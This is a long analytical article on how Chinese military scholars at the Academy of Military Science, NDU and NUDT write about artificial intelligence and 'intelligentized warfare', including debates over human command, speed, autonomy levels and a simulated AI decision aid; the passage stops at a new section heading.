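# Chinese military scholars on artificial intelligence: the Academy of Military Science, China Military Science and PLA Daily

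## The Academy, its journal and the army newspaper

The Academy of Military Science (AMS) is the research academy of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. It opened in Beijing in 1958 and answers to the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands the PLA and is chaired by Xi Jinping. AMS researchers write books on strategy, help compile the PLA's official vocabulary, and publish in journals and newspapers. Since the late 2010s they have written a good deal about artificial intelligence and how it may change war.

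Like the Academy's scholars, officers at military universities, staff colleges and line brigades write about artificial intelligence, often on the same newspaper page. English-language accounts tend to call all of these people "PLA thinkers" or "Chinese strategists". Those labels hide where a text comes from, which matters because an academy's textbook and a brigade officer's newspaper essay are very different evidence of what the PLA intends.

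### A research academy and two universities

Iida calls AMS the PLA's think-tank in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, a survey from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies. AMS does the work of a think tank, but unlike most Western think tanks, which sit outside the chain of command, it belongs to the armed forces and some of its researchers are generals. Its best-known book abroad is the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*. According to Iida, that edition treats materials, energy and information as the three elements of war and argues that information is becoming the critical one.

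AMS also contributes to more official texts. *新版《军语》新词新义折射备战打仗鲜明导向* (康 and 贾, 2026), a November 2026 PLA Daily report that China National Radio carried, describes a new edition of the *Junyu* (军语), the PLA's dictionary of military terms. The dictionary has gone out to the whole force, and more than 80 percent of its content has changed since the 2011 edition. AMS specialists helped compile the new edition, and one of them called it an authoritative dictionary for giving the force a common understanding of operations.

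The National Defense University (NDU) and the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) are separate institutions, and both exist mainly to teach. NDU prepares officers for senior and joint command, and its authors on AI come from units such as the Joint Operations College and the National Security College. NUDT trains scientists and engineers and also does laboratory work. In *The People’s Liberation Army’s Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the American research organization RAND, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) cite a Chinese state television program of January 2026 about NUDT's tests of swarm software, according to which a single operator can control more than 200 drones. The roles of AMS, NDU and NUDT overlap, since a reorganization in 2017 put several technical institutes under AMS. Still, an NUDT author on drone swarms may be more likely than a strategist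 at AMS or NDU to have colleagues who fly them.

### The journal and the newspaper

*China Military Science* (中国军事科学) is AMS's journal, a Chinese-language bimonthly for officers and military scholars. It also publishes work from other institutions, so not every contributor is an AMS researcher. Foreign studies of Chinese military AI can overlook the journal. For example, Wang and colleagues reviewed 16 journals for RAND, largely engineering titles such as *Acta Armamentarii* and *Tactical Missile Technology*, but did not include *China Military Science*.

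PLA Daily (解放军报), the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, is much easier to get hold of. It runs theory articles on a page called Military Forum (军事论坛). In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025), a colonel in Japan's army, reports that the newspaper typically publishes four articles on military theory every Tuesday and Thursday. He counted about 370 in 2023, which fits four on each day with some gaps in the year.

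The page looks more like a discussion forum than an official gazette. In issues from 2019 and 2020, it names the responsible editor and gives an email address at a commercial provider. On 7 May 2020, one of its headings was "contending views" (观点争鸣), and it carried an essay on the dangers of military AI (解放军报, 2020). The format was still in use on 24 November 2026, when *理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革* (张 and 孟, 2026) discussed how AI changes the way commanders come to understand a battlefield.

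Other Chinese outlets often reprint these essays. Wang and colleagues take the reprints as a sign that the ideas are getting attention among PLA units and leaders as well as the wider public. Reprinting does widen the readership, but it is weak evidence of leaders' attention because a news site can copy an article that no leader has noticed.

### Mechanization, informatization, intelligentization

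Three words recur in nearly all of this writing, and they come in a fixed order. In 2020 Xi summed up the PLA's modernization as mechanization, informatization and intelligentization. Wang and colleagues explain the sequence this way:

- **Mechanization** (机械化) is the large-scale modernization of weapons until the PLA matches other major militaries in quantity and quality.
- **Informatization** (信息化) is the use of information technology to draw digital data from those weapons and connect them.
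- **Intelligentization** (智能化) builds on both. Modern weapons produce more data than people can handle, so the PLA wants AI to manage the data, automate weapons and speed up decisions.

Equipping an army with tanks is an example of mechanization. Connecting the tanks to a shared network so that they can report their position and fuel is informatization. Using software to read the reports of a hundred tanks and propose where to send them is intelligentization.

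PLA authors also use these words for forms of war, where they apply a stricter test. An essay in 解放军报 (2019) of 20 June lists three things that must change before a new form of war exists: the technology of the main weapons, the organization of forces, and the way those forces fight. The change in weapons is decisive, and the other two follow from it. The essay's author judged by this test that war was still moving into the advanced stage of its informatized form, with intelligentized features growing more obvious. Iida quotes a similar judgment from the Chinese government's defense white paper of the same year, that "intelligentized warfare is on the horizon". The passage he quotes from the 2015 white paper mentions only informatization. PLA authors therefore use the term intelligentized warfare (智能化战争) for a form of war that they expect.

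Chinese military writers disagree on whether intelligentized warfare is a separate stage. Ren Zehua and Jing Bing of the PLA Army Infantry College, whom Iida quotes, called it "the highest form of informatized warfare", while others see a break as sharp as the one gunpowder made. Official language has changed slowly. In *The Development and Challenges of China’s Military Intelligentization*, an article from Taiwan's defense research institute, Chai and Hsieh (2024) thought the PLA might revise its strategic guideline from winning informatized wars to winning intelligentized ones. Two years later, the AMS specialist who spoke about the new *Junyu* dictionary still said that it met the needs of joint operations under future informatized conditions. The new entries that 康 and 贾 list in their press report include saturation attack by unmanned swarms, but they quote no entry on intelligentization.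 Their report is not enough to establish what the dictionary contains, but it suggests that the theory page is a poor guide to the PLA's official vocabulary.

Translation can also mislead. An essay in 解放军报 (2020) of 11 February contrasts informatized operations, which have the "human in the loop", with intelligentized ones, which have "data in the loop". In debates about autonomous weapons, "human in the loop" means that a machine cannot act until a person approves. In the essay, the contrast is about whether fighting depends mainly on human intelligence or on flows of data, and it does not indicate who approves a strike. Even careful specialists make mistakes. The English version of Iida's article at one point prints the Chinese characters for intelligentized warfare after the words "informatized warfare".

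### How much authority a text carries

The weight of a PLA text depends on who issues it and whom it binds. The orders, regulations and guidelines of the Central Military Commission carry the most weight. They bind the whole force, and outsiders seldom see them in full. The *Junyu* ranks just below them because the whole force must use it, but it defines terms and does not commit anyone to a plan. White papers state the government's public position and are written with foreign readers in mind.

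A doctrinal textbook such as *The Science of Military Strategy* ranks clearly lower. An institution puts its name to the book and officers study from it, but it is not an order. A journal article has the backing of its authors and whatever review the editors gave it. A signed newspaper essay has the least authority of these texts, and is usually short and often written by one or two officers. This ranking is rough and based more on the nature of the texts than on any rule. A general's article in *China Military Science* may well reveal more than a textbook chapter that a committee wrote.

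Official approval matters at every level, but it is easy to overinterpret. The Central Military Commission controls PLA Daily, so editors publish an essay on the Military Forum page only if they find it politically acceptable and worth officers' time. Publication does not mean that the Commission has adopted the argument or that the author knows the PLA's actual plans.

Iida's survey includes two PLA Daily essays from early 2019 that take different views of AI's role in strategic decisions. On 15 January, Li Minghai of NDU wrote that advances in neural networks could eventually lead to strategic decisions with no human involvement. On 18 April, a group from AMS wrote that humans must keep the final say over strategy however fast AI improves. Li was predicting what could happen and the AMS group was saying what should, so the essays do not directly contradict each other, but a single policy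 could not follow both. The AMS title begins with "also discuss" (也谈), a conventional Chinese way of joining an existing argument.

PLA authors themselves see a gap between military theory and practice. *智能化技术赋能军事理论转化运用* (李, November 2026), another Military Forum essay, treats putting theory into practice as work still to be done and proposes using AI to help.

### AMS authors, and authors who are not

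Evidence that a writer works at AMS must come from a byline, an author's note or a scholar who has checked one. The essay of 18 April 2019 meets that standard, because Iida attributes it to Yuan Yun, Gao Dongming and Zhang Yujun of AMS, though without giving rank or department. They mainly argue that AI should take over much tactical command and part of campaign planning, while people keep control of strategy. Iida also lists Yuan as lead author, with Guo Yonghong and Bai Guangwei, of a PLA Daily article of 12 September 2019 on how to combine mechanization, informatization and intelligentization.

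"Yuan Yun" may be Yuan Yi, an AMS researcher known for writing on AI, since the characters for *yi* (艺) and *yun* (芸) look much alike. This is plausible but only a guess. Such errors do happen. Wang and colleagues, for example, print "Lu Yuanchen" for a general whose name, 吕运成, is romanized as Lü Yuncheng.

Sun Bolin is a more certain case. The author's note to 孙 (2026), an article on AI in the military field, identifies him as an AMS researcher and major general, born in 1936. He specializes in military systems engineering. He once headed the academy's institute for operations research, the mathematical study of how to use forces and resources, and later helped to direct its research. In the article, he argues that AI is speeding up the growth of "new quality combat forces", the PLA's current term for units built around emerging technology. He submitted it in September 2025, when he was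 close to ninety. His career gives him standing as an engineer, but it does not make the article a statement by the academy's present leadership.

The table sets these authors beside others whom Iida and the RAND paper cite. All the articles appeared in PLA Daily except Sun's.

| Authors | Institution | Date | Who gives the affiliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan Yun, Gao Dongming, Zhang Yujun | AMS | 18 April 2019 | Iida |
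| Sun Bolin | AMS | 2026 | Author's note in 孙 |
| Li Shijiang, Yang Ziming, Chen Fenyou | NDU, Joint Operations College | 26 July 2018 | Iida |
| Li Minghai | NDU, National Security College | 15 January 2019 | Iida |
| Pei Shuai, Shi Haiming, Huo Jianglei | NUDT | 12 September 2024 | Wang and colleagues |
| Ren Zehua, Jing Bing | PLA Army Infantry College | 9 March 2018 | Iida |
| Gao Kai, Chen Liang | Air defense brigade, Eastern Theater Command | 23 January 2025 | Wang and colleagues |
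| Lu Rui, Wang Liying, Geng Shuai | AMS, an army brigade, or both | 17 April 2025 | Wang and colleagues |

### Two attributions that go wrong easily

*The Science of Military Strategy* is the title of more than one book. AMS published the 2013 edition. NDU published the 2020 edition, as Mayer (2025) correctly states in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, and that edition gives far more room to AI. Readers who know the AMS book can easily take the later one for its successor and wrongly conclude that AMS moved from informatized to intelligentized warfare in seven years. The 2020 edition is evidence of what NDU taught. Mayer also reads it as a decisive turn in PLA doctrine, but one university's textbook is limited evidence for so broad a claim.

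The affiliation in the last row of the table is harder to settle. In April 2025, Lu Rui, Wang Liying and Geng Shuai published an essay on unmanned forces moving from a supporting role in battle to the lead. Early in the RAND paper, Wang and colleagues list the institutions behind a set of PLA Daily articles, and they cite this essay directly after the "Strategic Consultation Center" of AMS. The item just before that center is a heavy combined-arms brigade, which has no citation of its own. Two pages later, they attribute the essay to "Lu, Wang, and Geng (2025) and others" from that brigade, which they place in the Eastern Theater Command, and do not mention AMS.

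This need not be an error, since officers from a brigade and researchers from an academy can sign an article together, and one citation in the RAND list may cover both institutions. Only the printed byline can show which institution each author belongs to. Until someone checks the byline, the essay is safe to cite as PLA writing on unmanned forces, but not as the view of AMS.

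## How the writings say AI will change war

Intelligentized warfare is the form of war that PLA authors expect once AI takes part in planning, commanding and fighting throughout a force. Some English-language studies, such as Pollpeter and Kerrigan's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021), call it "intelligent warfare". The press report on the new *Junyu* dictionary gives no official definition of the term, though 康 and 贾 mention a new entry on "bionic robot technology" and find that terms about information now appear across operations, political work and support. The essays are the best guide to the term's meaning until someone quotes the dictionary.

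*How to Learn War from War in the Intelligent Age* (智能时代如何从战争中学习战争), a PLA Daily essay of 3 November 2026 by Yuan Yi, Ye Xiongbing and Qin Junfei, is one of the fullest recent accounts. It lists four basic features of an intelligentized combat system: people and machines work together, functions are spread across many platforms, the platforms deploy over a wide area, and they combine their effects across domains. The lead author is probably the AMS researcher of the same name, but the newspaper's website doesn't give affiliations that would confirm this.

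Intelligentized warfare differs from informatized warfare mainly in whether people or software interpret the data. In an informatized air defense unit, networked radars pass their tracks to an officer, who decides which launcher should fire at which target. In an intelligentized unit, software ranks the targets, assigns launchers within limits the officer sets, and adjusts its ranking after each raid. Iida calls this "human-machine collaborative decision making."

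Using drones does not by itself make a war intelligentized. When a soldier steers a quadcopter by remote control and picks the target, the weapon is unmanned, but a person still does all the thinking. Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng (2026), in *Grasping the Features of the Intelligentized Evolution of Combat Systems* (把握作战体系智能化演进特征), describe three stages of development. Armies first add AI to their existing structure, then rebuild command and units around it, and finally field systems that learn and adapt largely by themselves. They insist that even the last stage is not simply "unmanned". PLA Daily published their essay on 12 November, also without naming their institutions.

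In March 2026 a military spokesman named intelligentization among the priorities of the defense budget for the first time, as Guo (2026) reported in *Defense Spending Mentions "Intelligentization" for the First Time* (国防支出首提“智能化”). Zhang Junshe, a military commentator, told Guo that the PLA had largely completed mechanization and made important progress in informatization, but had only just started on intelligentization.

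### From AlphaGo to a theory of war

In January 2016, before the subject became famous, PLA Daily published an article by Pang Hongliang, usually identified as an NDU scholar, on the dawn of an intelligentized military revolution. Pang started from American policy. In the preface to Kania (2017), *Battlefield Singularity*, Paul Scharre describes AI as a major component of the Pentagon's strategy to restore its technological dominance.

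Two months later AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Participants at a workshop discussed what the match meant for military command, and *China Military Science* printed a summary of their views the same year. The summary shows that the question had reached AMS's journal, but it is poor evidence of AMS's own view because it collects the opinions of several people. *AlphaGo and Beyond* (Kania, 2017) connects the PLA's interest in intelligentized warfare with the Lee Sedol match and with AlphaGo's later win over Ke Jie in Wuzhen.

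Most of the later essays rest on an argument that their authors seldom write out in full:

1. Once armies can use a technology, it forces them to fight in new ways.
2. AI shortens the OODA loop, the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting.
3. The side that decides faster wins.
4. War is therefore taking a new form, in which China could overtake the United States.

### Does usable technology force new ways of fighting?

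PLA authors often cite Friedrich Engels to support this claim. *Grasping the Timing and Trend of Military Intelligentization* (把握军事智能化发展时与势), a PLA Daily essay of October 2026, opens with his remark that technical advances, once armies use them, almost forcibly change the way of fighting, often against the commander's will.

In April 2026 a PLA Daily commentary called that year's US-Israeli campaign against Iran a "turning point" for AI-driven warfare, according to Liu in *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*. It said AI had for the first time been used at every stage of operations, from analyzing intelligence and identifying targets to planning strikes and assessing the results. The commentary urged the PLA to concentrate on situational awareness, including systems that track an enemy in real time and predict what the enemy intends. Liu names no author or institution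 for the commentary.

The campaign shows that an army can use AI at every step of a large air war. It is much weaker evidence about a war between equals, because Iran had no comparable system that could mislead or outpace the American one. It also does not show how much AI contributed to the result.

PLA authors also complain that the new technology is changing too little. Zhang Xicheng (2026), in *Strive to Be First on the Intelligentization Track* (在智能化赛道上奋勇争先), describes units that have received new equipment but still plan from old experience. Zhang warns that smart weapons without shared data or trained people are scattered "technological ornaments". PLA Daily published the essay in late November, with no institution in the byline. Zhang would have had little reason to write it if technology forced change as directly as Engels thought. Engels's remark may hold over decades, but it is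 a poor basis for predicting when the PLA will fight differently.

### Does AI shorten the OODA loop?

Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng, whose November essay names no institutions, give the most detailed account of how AI might change war. In older wars, they write, reports went up the chain of command to one commander, whose judgment got worse when there was more information than a brain could handle. They say algorithms can now compare data from radio, computer networks and other sources in seconds or less, and might even identify an enemy commander's personal habits from large volumes of intercepted communications.

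The two authors also want commanders to look for a "satisfactory" plan rather than the best one, because when the situation shifts faster than anyone can analyze it, the best plan may be out of date by the time a staff has found it. Software would list the options and estimate the odds and cost of each, and the commander would choose the one that adapts best. For example, a commander with ten minutes to choose among six routes would take a good one and keep the means to switch.

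Chinese military writers often claim that AI speeds up the observe-orient-decide-act loop. In *PLA Watch #18*, Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026) found several PLA articles that made this claim after the Iran campaign. The claim is fairly convincing for observing and orienting, where staffs spend much of their time reading and comparing reports. It is less convincing for acting, because a ship takes just as long to reach its station however quickly the order was written.

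Yuan and his co-authors concede a version of this. They say that efforts to make weapons faster and run combat systems more quickly are nearing physical limits, with rapidly shrinking returns. This complicates the simple argument from speed, and they respond by arguing that something else has to be fast.

### Does the faster side win?

"Winning mechanism" (制胜机理) is the PLA's term for what causes one side to win in a given form of war. Yuan and colleagues keep the old rule that the fast beat the slow, but argue that each form of war has its own kind of speed. The table gives their comparison, with a simple example of each.

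| Form of war | What has to be fast | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanized | Troop movement and weapon strikes | A tank column reaches a bridge first |
| Informatized | The operation of the combat system | A radar track reaches a launcher in seconds |
| Intelligentized | The system's improvement during the war | A jammer gets new software before the next raid |

They call the last kind of speed wartime evolution of the combat system, and they have in mind recent wars in which drones and counter-drone defenses were repeatedly cracked and upgraded. They see three ways for a system to evolve. A single platform can learn alone, as when an aircraft updates its electronic warfare software in flight after losing contact with its base. A digital twin, a detailed virtual copy of the battlefield or the system, can take in combat data and test new software before the real system receives it. Platforms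 can also share what they learn, so that an aircraft that has just fought in one area passes the lesson within minutes to others fighting elsewhere.

The most original argument Yuan and his co-authors make is about data. They argue that in peacetime an army has only small samples of how an enemy's equipment and tactics really work, while fighting provides large ones. A learning system should therefore improve much faster in war than before it, and an enemy's secret weapon or tactic should lose its surprise after a few encounters. They add that opponents of similar strength are unlikely to win quickly, so the side that learns faster pulls ahead as the war goes on. They offer no measurements, and their scenes of aircraft sharing lessons in mid-battle are forecasts.

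NDU's Li Minghai was writing about algorithms in competition much earlier, and introduced the term "algorithm game" in early 2019. In *The “Algorithm Game” and Its Implications for Chinese War Control*, Wang and Dotson (2019) studied what the concept implied about managing escalation, a different goal from acting faster than the enemy.

All of this depends on the learning system having an accurate picture of the situation, and AlphaGo was a misleading early example in this respect. Go players see the whole board, command identical stones and take turns under fixed rules, and a program can practice against itself millions of times. In war the forces are unequal, much of the enemy is hidden, and chance matters. Yin, Zhao and colleagues, civilian computer scientists at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, draw a similar contrast even between Go and military wargames in *Intelligent Decision Making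 Technology and Challenge of Wargame* (2023). Wargames, they write, have asymmetric sides, more realistic randomness and riskier decisions.

AI programs have beaten top players at poker and the video game StarCraft, even though each side sees only part of the play. But these games have fixed rules and allow endless practice. A real enemy can build dummy tanks, send false radio traffic or tamper with the data that a system learns from, a danger that Sheng and colleagues list themselves. If an army is deceived, acting quickly only leads it to make mistakes sooner.

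Yuan and his co-authors come close to this objection when they recommend studying when and how enemy platforms update their software, so that the PLA can block the updates. An opponent could do the same to the PLA. It could also show a false pattern for a week, let the PLA's systems adapt to it, and then attack in another way. Fast learning probably helps a side that can check what it learns, which is a much narrower claim than saying the faster side wins.

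### A new form of war, and a chance to overtake?

Chinese scholars outside the PLA also dispute whether AI creates a new form of war. In *The Influence of AI Technology on the Form of War and Its Strategic Significance* (人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义, 2020), Jia Zifang of China Foreign Affairs University and Wang Dong of Peking University agree that AI improves individual units, makes unmanned ones cheaper, allows looser networks and accelerates the OODA loop. But they conclude that the result is still informatized war, fought with intelligent units. They treat current AI as a tool that processes data under clear rules. If they are right, the United States would keep much of its lead in networks and sensors in the next war.

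The hope of overtaking rivals depends on the view that a new form of war reduces the value of old advantages. Zhang Xicheng warns that preparing for intelligentized war is like a quiz question that goes to whoever presses the buzzer first, and that an army half a beat late will hardly get another chance to "overtake on the bend" (弯道超车).

Chai and Hsieh, writing from Taiwan in 2024, also saw a window of opportunity for China to narrow the military gap. They doubted that China could soon catch up in military AI, partly because of American technology controls, but thought it might compensate by focusing on particular kinds of operation or combining existing equipment in new ways. Computing power remains a constraint. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, acknowledged that American laboratories had ten to a hundred times more computing power, according to the English translator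 of Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng's *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2025).

Wartime learning would make overtaking even harder. Yuan and his co-authors expect the strong to get stronger as a war continues. If combat is the best source of data, a military that has been fighting with AI starts with the advantage, and in 2026 that was the American military. China could still gain from a shift in the form of war, particularly close to its own coast, but nothing in the four-step argument shows that the shift would favor the side that starts behind.

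### Swarms, minds and designed wars

Three themes recur in the writings, whatever the writers think of the larger argument, and the most concrete is massed unmanned systems. In January 2026 Pei Shuai and Shi Haiming predicted in *Unmanned Combat Forces Rise Strongly* (无人作战力量强势崛起) that cheap drones would increasingly break through advanced defenses by saturation, meaning that more arrive at once than the defender can shoot down. They cited a Swedish exercise in which one soldier controlled about a hundred drones. They also expected lighter and more efficient lasers, microwave weapons and interceptor drones, so they forecast a contest between attack and defense rather than a lasting advantage for swarms. The byline places both men at NDU's College of Military Management, but the RAND paper placed them at NUDT in 2024, so they may have moved.

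Cognitive domain operations are actions meant to change what an opponent's leaders, troops or public perceive and believe. The "cognition" in Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng's title refers instead to how one's own commanders understand a battle. Major General Zhu Xiaoqian gave cognitive domain operations a central place in an August 2026 article in *China Military Science*. Bloomberg reported on the article, and a Ukrainian news site retold that report in Internetua (2026), *Chinese Military Theorists Outlined the Role of AI in the Wars of the Future*. According to the retelling, Zhu expects cognitive warfare to become the basis of advanced combat power, in contrast to the traditional physical domain, and wants the PLA to use AI to stay ahead in situational awareness, command decisions and psychological warfare.

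Zhu's advice on command is more conventional, recommending that the PLA collect huge amounts of battlefield data, display the situation in real time, let algorithms work out the best plans and use AI to automate decisions as events unfold. Seeking the best plan fits badly with the "satisfactory" answer that PLA Daily recommended three months later. Zhu also thinks technological self-reliance could let China gain large strategic benefits from fairly small investments, through weapons such as anti-ship ballistic missiles and unmanned systems.

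Zhu is not an AMS author, although AMS publishes the journal. The retelling describes him as head of the PLA's Engineering University, probably the Army Engineering University. A second article in the same journal, by scholars from that university and NUDT, gives machines a more modest role, helping commanders process information and form their own plans. There is a separate dispute over who keeps the final decision. PLA Daily has long held that AI cannot replace commanders, as Lim (2026) notes in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*.

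According to a PLA saying, first-class armies design wars while lesser ones respond to them. This means that an army should first imagine the war it wants to fight and then build weapons, units and training to suit. Yuan and his co-authors do not repeat the saying in their essay of 3 November 2026, but they apply part of the idea when they ask designers to build the capacity to learn into combat systems from the start. They also give a good reason to doubt the rest of it, writing that an army can seldom discover an enemy's weak points, tactics and real strength before the fighting begins, and that a war designed without that knowledge will need redesigning once it starts.

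### An NDU view of general intelligence

Rong and Hu asked broader questions in PLA Daily on 21 January 2025. Both belong to NDU's Joint Operations College, and Hu, who held the rank of major general, was chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. They wrote about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities comparable to a human's. The Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI", but they make clear that they mean AGI by using the English abbreviation through most of the essay.

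They begin with the view that today's AI merely improves existing weapons, and recall that many countries once expected too much of cyberweapons. They argue that AGI would be different, mainly because it would speed up science and technology as a whole, and expect it to disrupt the concept of war far more than mechanization or informatization did.

Rong and Hu are much less sure than the advocates of speed that AGI would bring victory. They think better intelligence could prevent some of the miscalculations that lead to war, but that systems nobody fully understands would create their own "artificial intelligence fog." Precise predictions might make leaders overconfident, and if attack became easier than defense, striking first could look like the safest choice. They also doubt that AGI could rewrite the theory of war, because war is a practical activity and AGI has no grasp of the practice.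 They think the form of war may change, but its essence will still be forcing an enemy to submit.

The essay is more a series of questions than a program. Its translator found no follow-up in the PLA's writing of 2025 and 2026, which turned to practical matters such as procurement and the use of DeepSeek's models. Rong and Hu's practical advice is to learn to cooperate with AGI and to guard against an adversary who uses it to strike by surprise.

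## What the writings say about human command and the risks of AI

Rong and Hu advise officers to cooperate with AI, but someone must still make the decision when the commander and the machine disagree. PLA Daily has assigned that decision to the commander since at least 2018. It usually argues from responsibility, and sometimes from the superior judgment of experienced officers. Only the argument from judgment weakens as AI improves, because it depends on officers having better judgment than the machine.

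### Who answers for a decision?

The argument from responsibility is short:

1. Someone must bear responsibility for decisions in war.
2. A machine cannot bear it.
3. The final decision must therefore stay with a person.

Lim paraphrases a 2025 PLA Daily article as arguing that AI cannot settle who has authority and responsibility, because only a human commander can bear the risks of war. A PLA Daily essay of 3 December 2026, *How Can Command Competence Meet the Challenge of Algorithms?* (作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战), credits algorithms with fast calculation and pattern recognition but leaves value judgments and "bearing ultimate responsibility" (承担终极责任) to people.

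The clearest AMS statement is the April 2019 essay by Yuan Yi (printed as "Yuan Yun" in Iida), Gao Dongming and Zhang Yujun. They reserved strategy for people but not most tactical command. This is more permissive than PLA Daily's usual line, and it fits poorly with the argument from responsibility, since a captain is responsible for ordering a strike on a house just as a general is responsible for a campaign.

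*Can AI Be a Good Company Commander?* (AI能当好连长吗), by Liu Zhucheng and He Lijun (2026), tells a story meant for ordinary soldiers. Some soldiers in the 77th Group Army had joked that if AI could command in battle, they would no longer need a company commander. Their political instructor set up a role-play in which he played a human commander and software following preset rules played an AI one. Exhausted soldiers on a mountain march asked for ten minutes' rest. The software checked their vital signs, found they were not at their physical limit and ordered them on. The instructor gave them a few minutes and used the time to tell a story from the Korean War.

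The instructor concluded that AI is a useful tool but cannot "shoulder the responsibility of the mission for us". However, his exercise mostly exposed a bad rule, because the software measured physical fatigue and ignored morale. A better program might have ordered the same rest. His point about responsibility still stands, since nobody could hold that program accountable either if the soldiers collapsed.

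Even so, the three steps prove less than PLA authors want. Commanders are already responsible for things their subordinates do without asking, so a colonel could in principle be responsible for a drone swarm too. The argument also needs the premise that people can fairly be held responsible only for what they could foresee and control. With that premise, it shows that a commander must have real control and can't merely sign what the software proposes.

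The Chinese government makes a similar argument in public. On 11 March 2026 a defense ministry spokesman, Senior Colonel Jiang Bin, said that letting algorithms decide who lives and dies erodes ethics and responsibility in war. He was answering a question about American use of AI against Venezuela and Iran, so his statement is better evidence of China's diplomatic position than of how the PLA will run its command posts. Chen reports in *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* that China forbids AI to lead its armed forces and that NDU's Joint Operations College confines its "virtual commander" to a laboratory.

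### Are experienced commanders better?

Some PLA authors also think commanders have abilities that machines lack. Wang Ronghui, formerly associated with the PLA's Academy of Armored Forces Engineering, argues that winning takes human initiative and creativity, according to the Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?*. Takagi found PLA Daily authors who expect people to remain the decisive factor at least until the "technological singularity", the hypothetical point when AI surpasses human intelligence.

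This case depends on having good commanders, and Lim argues that the PLA is running out of them. In January 2026 the defense ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. Their removal left the Commission with Xi, who is not a professional soldier, and Zhang Shengmin, a disciplinary officer who has never commanded troops in the field. Lim sees both the purges and the enthusiasm for AI as responses to Xi's distrust of his commanders' competence. The two trends are consistent with that explanation, but they are only circumstantial evidence of what Xi intends.

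### In, on and out of the loop

Lim reports that PLA Daily authors describe autonomy as a progression from "human-in-the-loop" to "human-on-the-loop" and then "human-out-of-the-loop". The clearest difference between the three is what happens when the officer does nothing. The table shows this for an air defense launcher facing incoming drones.

| Arrangement | The officer's part | If the officer does nothing |
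|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approves each shot | The launcher holds fire |
| Human-on-the-loop | Watches and can stop a shot | The launcher fires |
| Human-out-of-the-loop | Sets limits beforehand | The launcher fires with nobody supervising |

The scholars Lim describes want commanders to delegate limited autonomy and keep the authority to intervene. This is weaker than a promise that the commander decides, because the power to stop a shot is useful only if the officer notices the problem in time.

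### Is approval in seconds still a judgment?

The speed that PLA authors expect of future war puts pressure on all of this. Some of the 2023 PLA Daily articles in Takagi's survey forecast that AI decision-making will develop in three phases:

- **Advice.** A language model learns from a large collection of historical wars, and commanders ask it about similar cases while they analyze a mission.
- **Drafting.** The commander enters guidance, and the model writes reconnaissance plans, fire plans or a whole operational plan.
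- **Dominance.** AI works through the entire process from planning to combat and dominates decisions on the battlefield.

In the advice phase, the commander's role hardly changes. In the drafting phase, the commander can still reject a plan but may never see the options the model left out. If AI dominates decisions in the last phase, it is unclear what final say the commander would still have.

The evidence for reaching that last phase is thin. The PLA Daily authors cite AI's high scores on the American bar exam and a biology olympiad, and infer that AI could well surpass most commanders. But unlike war, exams have known answers and no opponent who changes the problem. Better AI could still get there, and some of the same authors expect that only another AI will then be able to defeat it. In that case, an army that waited for human approval would lose, at least where seconds matter.

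If software proposes twelve targets and an officer has thirty seconds to approve them all, that leaves two and a half seconds per target. This may be enough time to notice a hospital marked on the map, but not to check whether the sensor was right. The officer's approval is a judgment only if he or she has some information besides the recommendation, time to weigh it and a realistic chance of saying no.

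Bounded delegation is the authors' best reply, because the commander makes the judgment earlier. A commander might spend an hour deciding that the launcher may fire only at unmanned aircraft, inside a certain area, until nightfall. Within those limits the launcher acts at machine speed, and the commander can still cancel the permission. This is a reasonable way to keep responsibility if the fighting stays close to what the commander imagined.

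Some PLA authors in Takagi's survey expect AI to fight with novel tactics that defy common sense and existing theories of war. A human supervisor could not easily tell a brilliant maneuver from a malfunction, and so would not know when to intervene. In *The “Cans” and “Cannots” of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an article from the Chinese navy's newspaper, Zhang Long expects new weapon systems to "completely change the human-centered control and decision-making model". He also holds that officers, soldiers and ordinary people will still determine the outcome of a war. Both claims could be true over a whole war, but they give no guidance to an officer operating a launcher.

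### A decision aid for battalion commanders

Chinese researchers tested an AI command system in a simulated landing, and the test shows how much can happen before a commander decides anything. The English-language accounts seem to start with a South China Morning Post story, whose opening appears in 1001rss' *China deploys new battlefield AI in command tent. It outsmarts everyone*. The fullest account, CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026), traces the claims to a 12 March 2026 paper in the journal *Command Control and Simulation*. The paper is by a team under Bo Huang of NUDT, so the system is not an AMS project.

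The software combines language models with live battlefield data. It filters incoming reports, flags the main dangers and lists the information the commander still lacks. The researchers compared it with five military experts, with an average of 12 years' service, in a simulated assault on a beachhead. Under electronic jamming, the software recalled important data with more than 90 percent accuracy, which the experts could not match.

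The accounts disagree about the best-known result. According to CW Pakistan, the system let the command team act 43 percent faster "than before". The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation* reports instead that the AI made decisions 43 percent faster than experienced commanders. The first version, in which the system helps people decide faster, better fits the description of a decision aid. Neither figure measures whether the decisions were good, and the test was small, with five experts in one kind of simulation.

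The system as described belongs to the advice phase, and the commander keeps the final decision. But choosing what the commander sees is also an important decision. If the software discards a report of mines on the left side of the beach as noise, the commander will approve a route without knowing that mines were reported. Recall of 90 percent would mean losing five out of fifty important items, and that figure does not show whether the mine report was one of them.

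CW Pakistan adds, without offering evidence, that PLA culture discourages officers from taking responsibility for decisions, which gives them a reason to rely on such systems. If this is true, a rule that keeps the commander formally responsible could increase that reliance, because an officer who fears blame is safest when following the software.

### Bad data and deliberate deception

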